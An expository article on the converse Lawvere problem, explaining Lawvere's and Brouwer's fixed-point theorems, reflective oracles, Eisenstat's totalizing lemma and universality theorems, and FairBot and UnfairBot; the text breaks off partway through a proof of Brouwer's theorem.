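# Reflective oracles and the converse Lawvere problem: Sam Eisenstat's solution

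## The question Garrabrant asked in 2017

The converse Lawvere problem is a question in topology that came out of research on decision theory. The question is whether some topological space X has a continuous map onto the space of all continuous functions from X to the interval [0,1]. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed it in March 2017. He wanted the points of X to be agents and the functions to be their ways of responding to one another. Sam Eisenstat, who had discussed the problem with Garrabrant, answered a version of it that November, with computable functions in place of continuous ones. The problem takes its name from the category theorist William Lawvere's 1969 fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Cantor's diagonal argument.

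### From Cantor's diagonal to Lawvere's theorem

Cantor proved that no set A has a map onto the set of all functions from A to {0,1}. To see why, take any map e that assigns to each element a of A such a function, e(a), and write the functions out as the rows of a table. The entry in row a and column x is e(a)(x). Here is a small case, in which A has three elements:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
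| e(0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e(1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| e(2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| diagonal, flipped | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last line comes from reading down the diagonal (0, 1, 0) and changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0. It differs from e(0) in column 0, from e(1) in column 1 and from e(2) in column 2, so it is missing from the table. Adding it as a new row does not help. Higuchi (2026) points out in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that each new row brings a new diagonal entry, and the same test applies there.

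Lawvere saw that this argument hardly depends on the two values 0 and 1. It works because the swap changes every value. *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability* (Bauer, 2019) gives this version of Lawvere's theorem: if some e maps A onto B^A, the functions from A to B, then every map f from B to itself has a fixed point, that is, a b with f(b) = b.

The proof takes a few lines. Let f be any map from B to itself, and consider the function on A that sends x to f(e(x)(x)). It reads off the diagonal entry for x and then applies f, just as Cantor's argument reads off the entry and then swaps it. This is a function from A to B, and e maps onto all of those, so there is an a in A with

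e(a)(x) = f(e(x)(x)) for every x in A.

The equation holds for every x. Setting x = a gives e(a)(a) = f(e(a)(a)), so e(a)(a) is a fixed point of f.

Lawvere stated the theorem for any cartesian closed category. A category is a collection of objects and the allowed maps between them (for example, sets with all functions, or suitable spaces with continuous functions). It is cartesian closed if it has products A × B and function spaces B^A, and if maps from X × A to B correspond exactly to maps from X to B^A. "Onto" then means what nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* calls point-surjective, meaning that every point of the target comes from some point of the source. This generality is useful because a category can allow only a few maps. The function space contains only the allowed maps from A to B, so e has fewer maps to cover, and the conclusion applies only to allowed maps from B to itself.

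In ordinary set theory, the theorem is nearly always used to prove that something does not exist. If B has two different elements, the map that sends the first to the second and everything else to the first has no fixed point, so no A maps onto B^A. Cantor's theorem is the case B = {0,1}. Hence, as Bauer remarks, a surjection from A onto B^A forces B to be a single point, and any interesting example must come from outside classical sets.

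### Why the interval escapes the argument

Suppose first that X is a topological space and B is still {0,1}, with the discrete topology. The map that swaps 0 and 1 is continuous and has no fixed point, so Lawvere's theorem rules out a continuous surjection from X onto {0,1}^X for every X.

If we replace the two values 0 and 1 with the whole interval [0,1], the swap extends naturally to the map that sends b to 1 − b, which has a fixed point at 1/2. To repeat the diagonal argument, suppose e maps X onto [0,1]^X, the continuous functions from X to [0,1]. The function that sends x to 1 − e(x)(x) is continuous, so some a represents it, and setting x = a gives e(a)(a) = 1 − e(a)(a). The matching equation in Cantor's setting was a contradiction, but this one has the solution e(a)(a) = 1/2.

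Replacing 1 − b with another continuous map from [0,1] to itself will not bring the contradiction back, because every such map has a fixed point. Theorem of the Day's *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* gives this as the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, which says that every continuous map from a closed ball in n-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. If g is a continuous map from [0,1] to itself, then g(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so by continuity it equals 0 somewhere in [0,1].

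Some discontinuous maps of the interval have no fixed point, such as the map that sends 0 to 1 and everything else to 0. Applying such a map to the diagonal usually gives a discontinuous function on X, which e need not represent. But if X is discrete, meaning that every point is isolated, then every function on X is continuous, so Cantor's argument applies again and no surjection exists. The topology on X must therefore make some functions discontinuous.

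Counting does not answer the question either. There are more functions from [0,1] to itself than there are points in [0,1], but most of them are discontinuous. A continuous function is determined by its values at the rational numbers, so there are only as many continuous functions from [0,1] to itself as there are points in [0,1].

### The problem of 31 March 2017

In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, first posted on 31 March 2017, Garrabrant (2018) asked whether there is a topological space X with a continuous surjection from X to [0,1]^X. The post credits Qiaochu Yuan with pointing out the connection to Lawvere's theorem and with asking the same question about three years earlier.

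The word "converse" in the problem's later name is loosely apt. Lawvere's theorem starts from a surjection onto B^A and concludes that every map from B to itself has a fixed point. The interval already has this fixed-point property, and Garrabrant asked whether a corresponding surjection exists.

One technicality sits inside the question. Topological spaces in general do not form a cartesian closed category, as Higuchi notes, and for some spaces X no topology on the set of continuous functions makes [0,1]^X behave as a function space should. Garrabrant therefore asked for X "in some convenient category of topological spaces", meaning one of the restricted classes of spaces in which function spaces do behave. Garrabrant also offered a form of the question that avoids the topology of [0,1]^X altogether. Find a space X and a continuous map h from X × X to [0,1] such that, for every continuous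 f from X to [0,1], there is a point x_f with

h(x_f, x) = f(x) for all x in X.

This is Cantor's table again, with a continuum of possible entries. A surjection e defines a table by h(a, x) = e(a)(x), and a table h defines a map e that sends each a to the row h(a, ·). The two forms are equivalent in a cartesian closed setting, because continuous maps of two variables correspond one-to-one with continuous maps into a function space.

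### A space of agents

Garrabrant's main reason for asking concerned agents that face other agents. Suppose an agent makes an observation and then chooses between two actions. It may randomise, so its behaviour after each observation is described by the probability, in [0,1], that it takes the first action. If Y is the space of possible observations, the agent's policy is a function from Y to [0,1]. If all it observes is one other agent, then Y is the space X of agents, and the map from each agent to its policy goes from X to [0,1]^X.

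Garrabrant wanted this map to be continuous and surjective. Continuity ensures that a small change in an agent makes only a small change in its policy. Otherwise, a policy that responds continuously to what other agents do might not be a continuous function of the agents themselves. The map should be surjective so that every continuous policy has an agent that carries it out. Without surjectivity, the problem is trivial, since a space with one agent would do, and the resulting theory would exclude some policies only because the model has no agents for them.

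A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) doubted that it is reasonable to require agents to be continuous, and gave the game of Matching Pennies as an example. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose some agents in X show heads with a fixed probability p regardless of whom they meet, and suppose one can move through X so that p varies continuously. The best reply for the player who wants to match is always heads when p is above 1/2 and always tails when p is below 1/2. This reply jumps at 1/2, so no continuous policy can make it, and agents in X therefore cannot play Matching Pennies perfectly.

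The objection is correct, but the loss can be made as small as one likes. Let the winner gain 1 and the loser lose 1. If the matching player shows heads with probability q, that player's expected gain is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the perfect reply gains |2p − 1|. A continuous player can instead set 2q − 1 equal to k(2p − 1), capped at 1 and −1, for some large number k. This reply falls short of perfect play by at most 1/(4k), because it is imperfect only when p is close to 1/2, where the choice makes little difference. At least in this game, then, continuity rules out exact optimality but little else. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the theory of agents is for. An account of ideal rationality would ordinarily let an agent pick the better of two options, however small the difference.

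### Two families of fixed-point theorems

Garrabrant recommended a second motive to readers less interested in agents. Two groups of fixed-point theorems keep appearing in decision theory. One stems from Lawvere's theorem and includes the diagonal lemma, which logicians use to construct sentences that refer to themselves, and quines, which are programs that print their own text. This group also includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems and proofs that certain programs able to read each other's source code will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other group centres on Brouwer's theorem and includes Kakutani's generalisation of it, which is usually used to prove the existence of Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

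Proofs in Lawvere's group construct the fixed point by substituting a thing into itself, while those in Brouwer's group rely on the shape of a space. A continuous surjection from X to [0,1]^X would connect the two groups. Lawvere's theorem, with A = X and B = [0,1], would then imply that every continuous map from the interval to itself has a fixed point, which is Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. That result already has a short proof, but this one was attractive because it would explain the result through self-reference.

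### What a solution cannot look like

Garrabrant recorded two negative results along with the question. One is that no space X has a continuous surjection onto the continuous functions from X to the circle. This follows from Lawvere's theorem, because rotating the circle by a quarter turn is a continuous map that moves every point. Garrabrant recommended using this result as a quick test of any proposed construction. If the construction would work just as well with the circle in place of the interval, it is wrong. Like the interval, the circle is compact and connected, and the two look the same around every point except the interval's two ends, so the test rules out any construction that uses only properties of this kind.

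Garrabrant had at first asked for a homeomorphism between X and [0,1]^X, which is a stronger condition than a surjection. A homeomorphism is a continuous one-to-one correspondence whose inverse is also continuous. The other result is Eisenstat's proof that no such homeomorphism exists. The argument turns Lawvere's proof into a procedure. Suppose e is such a homeomorphism, with inverse s, and let g be any continuous map from [0,1] to itself.

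1. Form the function on X that sends x to g(e(x)(x)).
2. Apply s to this function, to get the point a of X that represents it.
3. Take the value e(a)(a), which Lawvere's proof shows to be a fixed point of g.

The first step depends continuously on g, and each later step depends continuously on the one before. The procedure therefore gives a continuous selection of fixed points, which is a continuous map Φ that assigns to each g a point Φ(g) with g(Φ(g)) = Φ(g).

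No such rule exists. For each number t between −1 and 1, let g_t be the map on [0,1] that sends x to x + t, with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. These maps vary continuously with t, since g_t and g_u never differ by more than |t − u| at any point. If t is positive, g_t moves every point except 1 to the right, so its only fixed point is 1. Similarly, if t is negative, the only fixed point is 0. At t = 0 the map is the identity and every point is fixed. So Φ(g_t) has to be 0 for all negative t and 1 for all positive t, which makes it discontinuous at t = 0 whatever value we choose there.

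*Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* (Szymik, 2012) gives a very similar family of maps on the interval [0,3], in which the only fixed point jumps from 2 to 1 as the parameter passes 1. Much more generally, Szymik proves that every convex set with more than one point in a Banach space has a continuous family of maps to itself with no continuous family of fixed points. A Banach space is a complete vector space with a notion of length, such as the line, the plane and many infinite-dimensional spaces. Replacing the interval by a square or a cube would therefore not make the homeomorphism possible.

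Eisenstat's argument rules out more than homeomorphisms, because it never uses the assumption that e is one-to-one. It requires only a continuous s that maps each function to a point representing it, and Higuchi carries out the corresponding construction in type theory from such an s. In terms of agents, if X exists, then every continuous policy has an agent, but no method of choosing an agent for each policy is continuous. As the policy varies smoothly, the chosen agent must somewhere jump from one part of X to another.

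### The ubiquitous version

On 20 October 2017, Garrabrant (2017) posed a stronger version of the question in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*. A continuous map f from X to Y is called ubiquitous if, for every continuous map g from X to Y, there is a point x with f(x) = g(x). The problem was to find a space X with a ubiquitous map from X to [0,1]^X.

A ubiquitous map f from X to Y is always surjective. For any y in Y, the constant map g that sends every point of X to y is continuous, so there is an x with f(x) = g(x) = y. Any solution to the new problem therefore also solves the old one.

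The extra strength comes from maps g that are not constant. Surjectivity means that for any fixed policy, some agent has it. Ubiquity means that we can assign a different policy to each agent, as long as the policy varies continuously with the agent, and some agent will have the policy assigned to it. Garrabrant wanted this to build FairBot, an agent that treats each opponent as that opponent treats it. FairBot's policy therefore has to refer to the agent that carries it out.

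Ubiquity is a strong condition, because a ubiquitous map f from X to [0,1]^X gives every continuous map k from [0,1]^X to itself a fixed point, the property that Brouwer proved for balls. Following f with k gives another continuous map from X to [0,1]^X, so there is an x with f(x) = k(f(x)), and f(x) is a fixed point of k. Szymik shows that this property fails for the space of continuous functions from [0,1] to itself, and a cut-off map gives a simple example. Let k take a function v to the function whose value at t is v(t) + t − 1/2, again cut off to stay in [0,1]. A fixed point of k would have to equal 0 for every t below 1/2 and 1 for every t above it, so it could not be continuous. The interval [0,1] therefore cannot be the X of the ubiquitous problem.

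## Reflective oracles and Eisenstat's main theorem

Eisenstat's answer puts programs in place of the points of X, and functions that programs can compute in place of continuous functions. Cantor's diagonal is an obstacle here too. The post that gave the answer, *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), starts from the oldest case. Suppose that some computable function f(i, n) lists all the computable functions from the natural numbers to themselves, so that each such function g is f(i, ·) for some index i. Then g(n) = f(n, n) + 1 is computable too, and has an index i of its own, which gives

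g(i) = f(i, i) + 1 = g(i) + 1.

No number satisfies this, so there is no such list.

Turing's universal machine does list all programs, and it avoids the contradiction because some programs never halt. Let f(i, n) be the output of program i on input n, with no value if the program runs forever. Some program i still computes g(n) = f(n, n) + 1 wherever f(n, n) has a value. On input i, this program starts by running itself on input i, and this repeats forever. So g(i) has no value, and the equation g(i) = g(i) + 1 is not a contradiction.

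That escape does not help with Garrabrant's question, because a policy must give a probability for every observation, so the list can contain only total functions, those with a value for every input. We cannot just remove the other programs, because no program can identify them all. With a halting oracle, which correctly reports whether an ordinary program halts on a given input, we could instead put 0 wherever a program has no value. But computing the repaired list requires the halting oracle, and the programs that can query that oracle form a larger class with its own diagonal function. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) encountered the same regress in game theory in *Reflective Oracles*. A player with a halting oracle can predict an ordinary program, but in general cannot predict an opponent who also has a halting oracle.

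### The definition

Reflective oracles stop the regress by answering some queries at random. The programs can toss coins and query an oracle O. A query is a triple (i, n, p) of a program i, an input n and a rational number p between 0 and 1. It means roughly "does program i output 1 on input n with probability above p?", and program i may itself query O. For each query, the oracle answers 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and its answers are independent even when a program repeats a query.

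For a given program and input, write P(1) for the probability that the program halts and outputs 1, and P(0) for the probability that it halts and outputs 0. These can add up to less than 1, because the program may run forever. The oracle is reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

- If P(1) > p, the answer is 1 with certainty.
- If 1 − P(0) < p, the answer is 0 with certainty.

The quantity 1 − P(0) is the probability that the program does not output 0, including the probability that it never halts. When P(1) ≤ p ≤ 1 − P(0), the oracle may return either answer or randomize between them. If the program always halts with output 0 or 1, then P(1) = 1 − P(0), so the oracle's answer is unrestricted only when p = P(1).

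According to jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, an early definition of reflective oracles required the answer 0 for any program that fails to halt regardless of the oracle, and a later version dropped this requirement, which made it much simpler to formalise ideal prediction with these oracles. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, requires a single crossover value q between P(1) and 1 − P(0), with the answer 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above it. Eisenstat's definition does not require this, so an oracle may answer 0 at one point of the open range and 1 at a higher point.

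### A program that does the opposite

P(1) and P(0) depend on O whenever the program queries O, so the definition is a demand for consistency and gives no recipe for finding the answers. The obvious way to attack it is with a program that queries O about whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. It outputs 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0. (Such a program exists, because a program can contain a description of its own code.)

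Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, so 1 − x would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, so 1 − x would be 1, again a contradiction. Therefore x = 1/2, and the definition allows the oracle to answer randomly because the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

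Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability. A deterministic oracle therefore cannot be reflective. If the program uses the threshold 1/3 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − x = 1/3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 2/3 rather than 1/2.

### Why reflective oracles exist

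For one program with one query, the intermediate value theorem is enough. Suppose the program halts within a fixed number of steps and queries O, perhaps many times, only about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2. Let x again be the probability that O answers 1, and let h(x) be the resulting probability that the program outputs 1. Since h is a polynomial, it is continuous. If h(1) ≥ 1/2, then x = 1 is consistent. If h(0) ≤ 1/2, then x = 0 is consistent. Otherwise h(0) > 1/2 > h(1), so h(x) = 1/2 for some x between 0 and 1, and that x is consistent.

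The full definition involves infinitely many programs that query O about one another. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano handle them all at once with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns a map F that assigns to each point x of a compact convex set K a nonempty, closed, convex subset F(x) of K. If the graph of F is closed, meaning that a limit of pairs (x, y) with y in F(x) is again such a pair, then some x belongs to F(x). Kakutani proved this in finite dimensions, and the proof for oracles uses Ky Fan's extension to infinitely many dimensions.

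The points of K are pairs of tables. One table, "query", gives a probability of the answer 1 for every query. The other, "eval", gives every program a number in [0,1], which is meant to be its chance of outputting 1. A program here includes its current state, so that one step of computation turns it into another program. Given a pair of tables, Fallenstein and colleagues specify which pairs count as corrected versions of it:

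1. The corrected answer to a query about a program at p is 1 if the program's eval is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any number in [0,1] is acceptable.
2. The corrected eval of a program comes from looking one step ahead. If the program halts with 0 or 1, its eval is that output. If it takes an ordinary step, its eval is that of the program it turns into. If it tosses a coin or queries the oracle, its eval is the average over the two possible continuations, with weights from the coin or from the query table.

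The acceptable answer jumps from 0 to 1 as eval passes p, so it is not a continuous function of eval. Kakutani's theorem allows this jump because every value in [0,1] is acceptable there, which makes the graph closed. The theorem gives a pair of tables that is a corrected version of itself, and the query table in that pair is the oracle. By induction on n, each program's eval is at least the probability that it has output 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it has output 0 within n steps. As n goes to infinity, these bounds become P(1) and 1 − P(0), which gives the two conditions in the definition.

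A program that cycles forever through the same states satisfies rule 2 with any eval, so there are many reflective oracles, which differ in how they treat programs that do not halt.

### How uncomputable they are

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could compute, to within 1/3, the probability x that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The program could then output 0 if this estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Such a program is deterministic, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, and the oracle must answer correctly with certainty. Thus x is either 0 or 1, and the estimate is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases. The program therefore outputs the opposite of the correct answer, a contradiction.

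Some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses at each answer probability that converge to the true value, though in general without showing how close they are. Leike and colleagues proved this with a tree search. At level k, the search tries tables that give each of the first k queries an answer probability in multiples of 2^(−k). It checks each table in finite time by running the programs involved for k steps. It extends the tables that pass and backs up when no extension passes. Because each level has finitely many tables, the search eventually settles on one at every level, and these tables converge to a reflective oracle.

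In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended the proof to the stricter definition with a crossover value and to programs with more than two possible outputs. They also note that some reflective oracles are not even limit-computable, because an oracle's answers about programs that never halt can encode any information.

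Reflective oracles are now used to model agents that predict one another. Each agent has to account for the others' predictions of it, so if they all tried to do this by simulating each other, the simulations would never finish. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to define agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and prove that such agents can form consistent predictions of each other. In this model, every agent queries the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call that assumption critical and find it hard to justify for human players, though perhaps more reasonable for members of a common culture.

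### The totalizing lemma

The main step towards Eisenstat's theorem is a way to make programs total. The totalizing lemma provides a computable procedure τ that turns any program i into a program τ(i) with two properties, for every reflective oracle O and every input n:

- With probability 1, τ(i) halts and outputs 0 or 1.
- τ(i) outputs 0 at least as often as i does, and outputs 1 at least as often as i does.

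The new program queries O about the old one instead of running it, using a binary search that can stop at any round. The search keeps an interval [p, q], initially [0, 1]. In each round, the program queries O on (i, n, r), where r is the midpoint of the interval, and tosses a fair coin.

1. If the coin shows heads, the program outputs the oracle's answer and stops.
2. If the coin shows tails and the answer is 1, the interval becomes [r, q].
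3. If the coin shows tails and the answer is 0, the interval becomes [p, r].

Each round stops the program with probability 1/2, so the chance that it runs forever is 0.

For a fixed sequence of answers, only the coins are random, and we can compute the probability that the program outputs 1. When the interval is [p, q], the program has already output 1 with probability p, has output 0 with probability 1 − q, and is still running with probability q − p. This is true at the start, and each round preserves it. In the next round, half of the remaining probability q − p goes to the output that matches the answer. If the answer is 1, the total for output 1 rises from p to the midpoint r, which is the new lower end. If the answer is 0, the total for output 0 rises from 1 − q to 1 − r, and r is the new upper end. The intervals shrink to a point p*, so for this sequence of answers the program outputs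 1 with probability p*.

The last step is to compare p* with P(1) and P(0), the probabilities that the original program i outputs 1 and 0. If the oracle answers 0 at q, then P(1) is at most q, since a larger P(1) would have forced the answer 1. Every upper end is either 1 or a point where the oracle answered 0, so P(1) is at most every upper end, and therefore at most p*. Similarly, if the oracle answers 1 at p, then P(0) is at most 1 − p, since otherwise 1 − P(0) would be below p and would have forced the answer 0. So p* is at most 1 − P(0). The post loosely describes the answer 1 at p as confirming a bound on the probability of outputting 1. The answer actually confirms the bound on the probability of outputting 0, and the lemma holds with that correction.

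If the oracle's answers are random, p* may be random too. But p* always lies between P(1) and 1 − P(0), so its average does as well. Since the coins are independent of the answers, this average is the probability that τ(i) outputs 1, and the lemma follows.

Suppose, for example, that a program outputs 1 with probability 0.7, outputs 0 with probability 0.1 and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer 1 below 0.7 and 0 above 0.9, and is unconstrained from 0.7 to 0.9. Here are the first five rounds if it answers 0 throughout the open range:

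| Midpoint | Answer | New interval | Has output 1 | Has output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (forced) | [0.5, 1] | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (open) | [0.5, 0.75] | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.625 | 1 (forced) | [0.625, 0.75] | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.6875 | 1 (forced) | [0.6875, 0.75] | 0.6875 | 0.25 |
| 0.71875 | 0 (open) | [0.6875, 0.71875] | 0.6875 | 0.28125 |

The last two columns give the total probability of each output up to that round, and they converge to 0.7 and 0.3. Output 0 receives all of the missing 0.2. If the oracle answers 1 throughout the open range instead, the new program outputs 1 with probability 0.9. If it answers every open query 0 or 1 with equal probability, the probability is about 0.79. In every case it lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

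This lemma has no analogue for ordinary computation. Suppose a computable procedure converted every deterministic program into one that always outputs 0 or 1 and agrees with the original wherever the original outputs 0 or 1. Consider the program that, on input n, runs the converted version of program n on n and outputs the opposite bit. This program always outputs 0 or 1, so its converted version agrees with it on every input. But on its own index, it outputs the opposite of what its converted version outputs, which is a contradiction.

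### The main theorem

A function g from the natural numbers to [0,1] is O-computable if some program with access to O halts with probability 1 on every input n, always outputs 0 or 1, and outputs 1 with probability g(n). The program outputs the result of a coin toss with bias g(n) rather than the number g(n) itself, much as an agent in Garrabrant's setting picks one of two actions.

Eisenstat's Theorem 1 states that for every reflective oracle O there is an O-computable map f from the natural numbers to the functions from the natural numbers to [0,1], such that every O-computable g equals f(i) for some i. Calling f O-computable means that a single program handles both arguments, i and n. The proof defines

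f(i)(n) = the probability that τ(i) outputs 1 on input n.

A single program computes this by constructing τ(i) from i and running it on n. Now let g be any O-computable function, and let i be a program that computes it. On input n, this program outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 with probability 1 − g(n). By the totalizing lemma, f(i)(n) is at least g(n) and 1 − f(i)(n) is at least 1 − g(n), so f(i)(n) = g(n).

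So the conversion changes no probabilities for programs that already halt. The other programs don't have to be found and removed from the list, because the oracle determines what function each one computes. In the terms of Garrabrant's question, the programs are the agents, and every O-computable policy towards programs belongs to some program. A commenter under the post thought this should be called by its established name, the "UTM property", after universal Turing machines, and Eisenstat agreed that it is a UTM property.

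Such a list is useful in the theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction, a model of ideal prediction, mixes all the hypotheses in a class and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. No program can list the computable probability measures, as Kusum explains, so the standard theory admits hypotheses whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The best predictor for that larger class is not computable, and the same problem arises relative to any deterministic oracle. With a reflective oracle, every program yields a proper probability measure, and one measure in the class is an optimal predictor for the whole class.

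### The diagonal test

Cantor's diagonal argument does not contradict the theorem, because the diagonal entry can be 1/2. The function g(n) = 1 − f(n)(n) is O-computable, since a program can run τ(n) on n and output the opposite. By the theorem, g = f(i) for some i, so f(i)(i) = 1 − f(i)(i) and the entry must be 1/2, as in the continuous case. The coin tosses in τ produce this value even if the oracle always gives the same answer at the borderline point 1/2. If that answer is always 1, the program τ(i) outputs 1 in the first round with probability 1/2. If it does not output 1 in that round, it queries points above 1/2, where the answer is always 0, and eventually outputs 0. If the answer at 1/2 is always 0, the two outputs are swapped and the probability is again 1/2.

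A stronger attempt uses a map with a jump, since such a map can lack a fixed point. Let g(n) be 0 when f(n)(n) is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. If g were O-computable with index i, then f(i)(i) would be 0 if it is above 1/2 and 1 if it is not, which is impossible. The natural program for g queries O on (τ(n), n, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. It computes g(n) correctly whenever f(n)(n) differs from 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer either way or at random, so the program may fail to output 1, the value of g(n). When run on its own index, the program does the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself, so it outputs 1 exactly half the time.

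## Self-reference, FairBot and Brouwer's theorem in the same post

By Theorem 1, every O-computable policy belongs to some program. FairBot needs more than this, because its policy refers to the program that carries it out. Eisenstat's Theorem 3 covers such cases by showing that the map f from Theorem 1 is also ubiquitous among O-computable maps. This means that for every O-computable map e from the natural numbers to the functions from the natural numbers to [0,1], there is a program i with f(i) = e(i), so program i has the policy that e assigns to it.

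### The proof of Theorem 3

Since e is O-computable, a single program E takes i and n as inputs, always outputs 0 or 1, and outputs 1 with probability e(i)(n). For each i, let s(i) be the program that has i written into its code and, on input n, runs E on i and n. Writing out s(i) is mechanical, so s is a computable map from programs to programs.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any such procedure s, there is a program i that has the same output probabilities as the program s(i) on every input. One such i reconstructs its own code, applies s to that code and runs the result.

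This program i therefore outputs 1 on input n with probability e(i)(n), and otherwise outputs 0. It always halts, so the totalizing lemma leaves its output probabilities unchanged, and f(i)(n) = e(i)(n) for every n. Theorem 1 is the special case in which e assigns the same function g to every program.

We can test Theorem 3 on a map that looks like a counterexample. Let e(i)(n) = 1 − f(i)(n), which assigns to each program the reverse of its own policy. The theorem gives a program i with f(i)(n) = 1 − f(i)(n) for every n, so its policy is 1/2 everywhere, whereas Cantor's argument only required the diagonal entry to be 1/2.

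A second test adapts the cut-off map that prevented the interval [0,1] from solving the topological version. Given an O-computable function d, the map k sends a function v to the function whose value at n is v(n) + d(n) − 1/2, cut off to stay in [0,1]. A fixed point of k must be 1 where d(n) is above 1/2 and 0 where d(n) is below 1/2, and it may take any value in [0,1] where d(n) is exactly 1/2. These are the conditions that a reflective oracle's answers satisfy, so we get a fixed point by letting v(n) be the probability that O answers 1 to the query of whether the program for d outputs 1 on n with probability above 1/2.

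### FairBot and UnfairBot

Garrabrant introduced the ubiquitous problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can read the other's source code. If f_A(B) is the probability that agent A cooperates with agent B, then A's payoff is 2f_B(A) − f_A(B), so A gains 2 if B cooperates and loses 1 if A itself cooperates. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, but either player does better by defecting if the other's choice is fixed.

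If the map from agents to policies is only surjective, then for any agent A there is an agent A′ that treats each B as B treats A. This is not yet fairness, because A′ copies how B treats A rather than how B treats A′. FairBot must be an A′ equal to A. Garrabrant derived its existence from ubiquity, but remarked that a weaker property might be enough. The derivation depended on a topological space that might not exist.

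Theorem 3 removes the condition when the agents are programs. An output of 1 means cooperation, and f(i)(n) is the probability that program i cooperates with program n. Let e(i)(n) = f(n)(i), so that e(i) is the policy of treating each program as it treats i. This map is O-computable, since a program can build τ(n) from n and run it on i. Theorem 3 then gives a program F with

f(F)(n) = f(n)(F) for every program n.

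This F is FairBot, which cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. In a single game the two may still act differently, because they randomize separately. If an opponent cooperates with FairBot with probability p, each player's expected payoff is 2p − p = p, so the best reply to FairBot is to cooperate with certainty.

UnfairBot does the reverse of what its opponent does. It comes from the map e(i)(n) = 1 − f(n)(i), which a program can compute by running τ(n) on i and flipping the output. Theorem 3 gives a program U with f(U)(n) = 1 − f(n)(U) for every n. Let a be the probability that FairBot cooperates with UnfairBot, and b the probability that UnfairBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's equation gives a = b, and UnfairBot's gives b = 1 − a, so both are 1/2.

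Garrabrant had already defined UnfairBot and calculated this value of 1/2 for the topological version, to answer a worry about paradox. In modal combat, an earlier framework in which agents act on what they can prove about each other, every agent either cooperates or defects. A perfectly fair agent and a perfectly unfair one could not both exist there, because their actions against each other would have to be both the same and different.

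FairBot's equation does not determine how FairBot treats itself, since for n = F it is just f(F)(F) = f(F)(F). The outcome depends on the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can fix an oracle's answers to any set of queries in advance and still make it reflective on all the others. So for any v in [0,1], we can fix the answers to queries about FairBot facing itself as 1 for thresholds below v and 0 for thresholds above v. FairBot makes only these queries when it faces itself, and the binary search in τ then makes it cooperate with probability v. The fixed answers are therefore correct, and the whole oracle is reflective.

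Two copies of FairBot always cooperate under some reflective oracles and always defect under others. In modal combat, however, they provably cooperate. Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other. Here, that selection can lead to either the best or the worst symmetric outcome.

### Brouwer's theorem from the diagonal

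Eisenstat also uses the list of O-computable functions to prove Brouwer's theorem, which says that every continuous map from the cube [0,1]^m to itself has a fixed point, for any positive whole number m. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* omits the word "continuous" from the theorem, but the proof uses continuity and the theorem is false without it.

A program cannot take a real number as input, so Eisenstat first defines what it means to compute h. He represents a point p of the cube by an oracle P that compares the coordinates of p with rational numbers. P returns 1 if the coordinate is above the rational and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, P may return either value, possibly at random. A program computes a coordinate of h if, given any such P, it always outputs 0 or 1 and outputs 1 with probability equal to that coordinate of h(p).

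The proof then has four steps.

1. **Every continuous h is computable from some oracle.** For each coordinate of h, each box with rational corners and each interval with rational ends, let the oracle record whether h maps the box into the interval in that coordinate. The program keeps an interval that contains the value it wants, initially [0,1], and uses P to search for ever smaller boxes around p. When it finds a box that h maps into the lower two-thirds of the interval, it outputs 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise continues with those two-thirds. When it finds one that h maps into the upper two-thirds, it does the same with output 1.
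2. **There is a reflective oracle above this one.** Let programs query the oracle from step 1 as well as the reflective oracle. The existence proof for reflective oracles still works, since a query to a fixed oracle is just one more kind of step in a computation. Call the new reflective oracle O.
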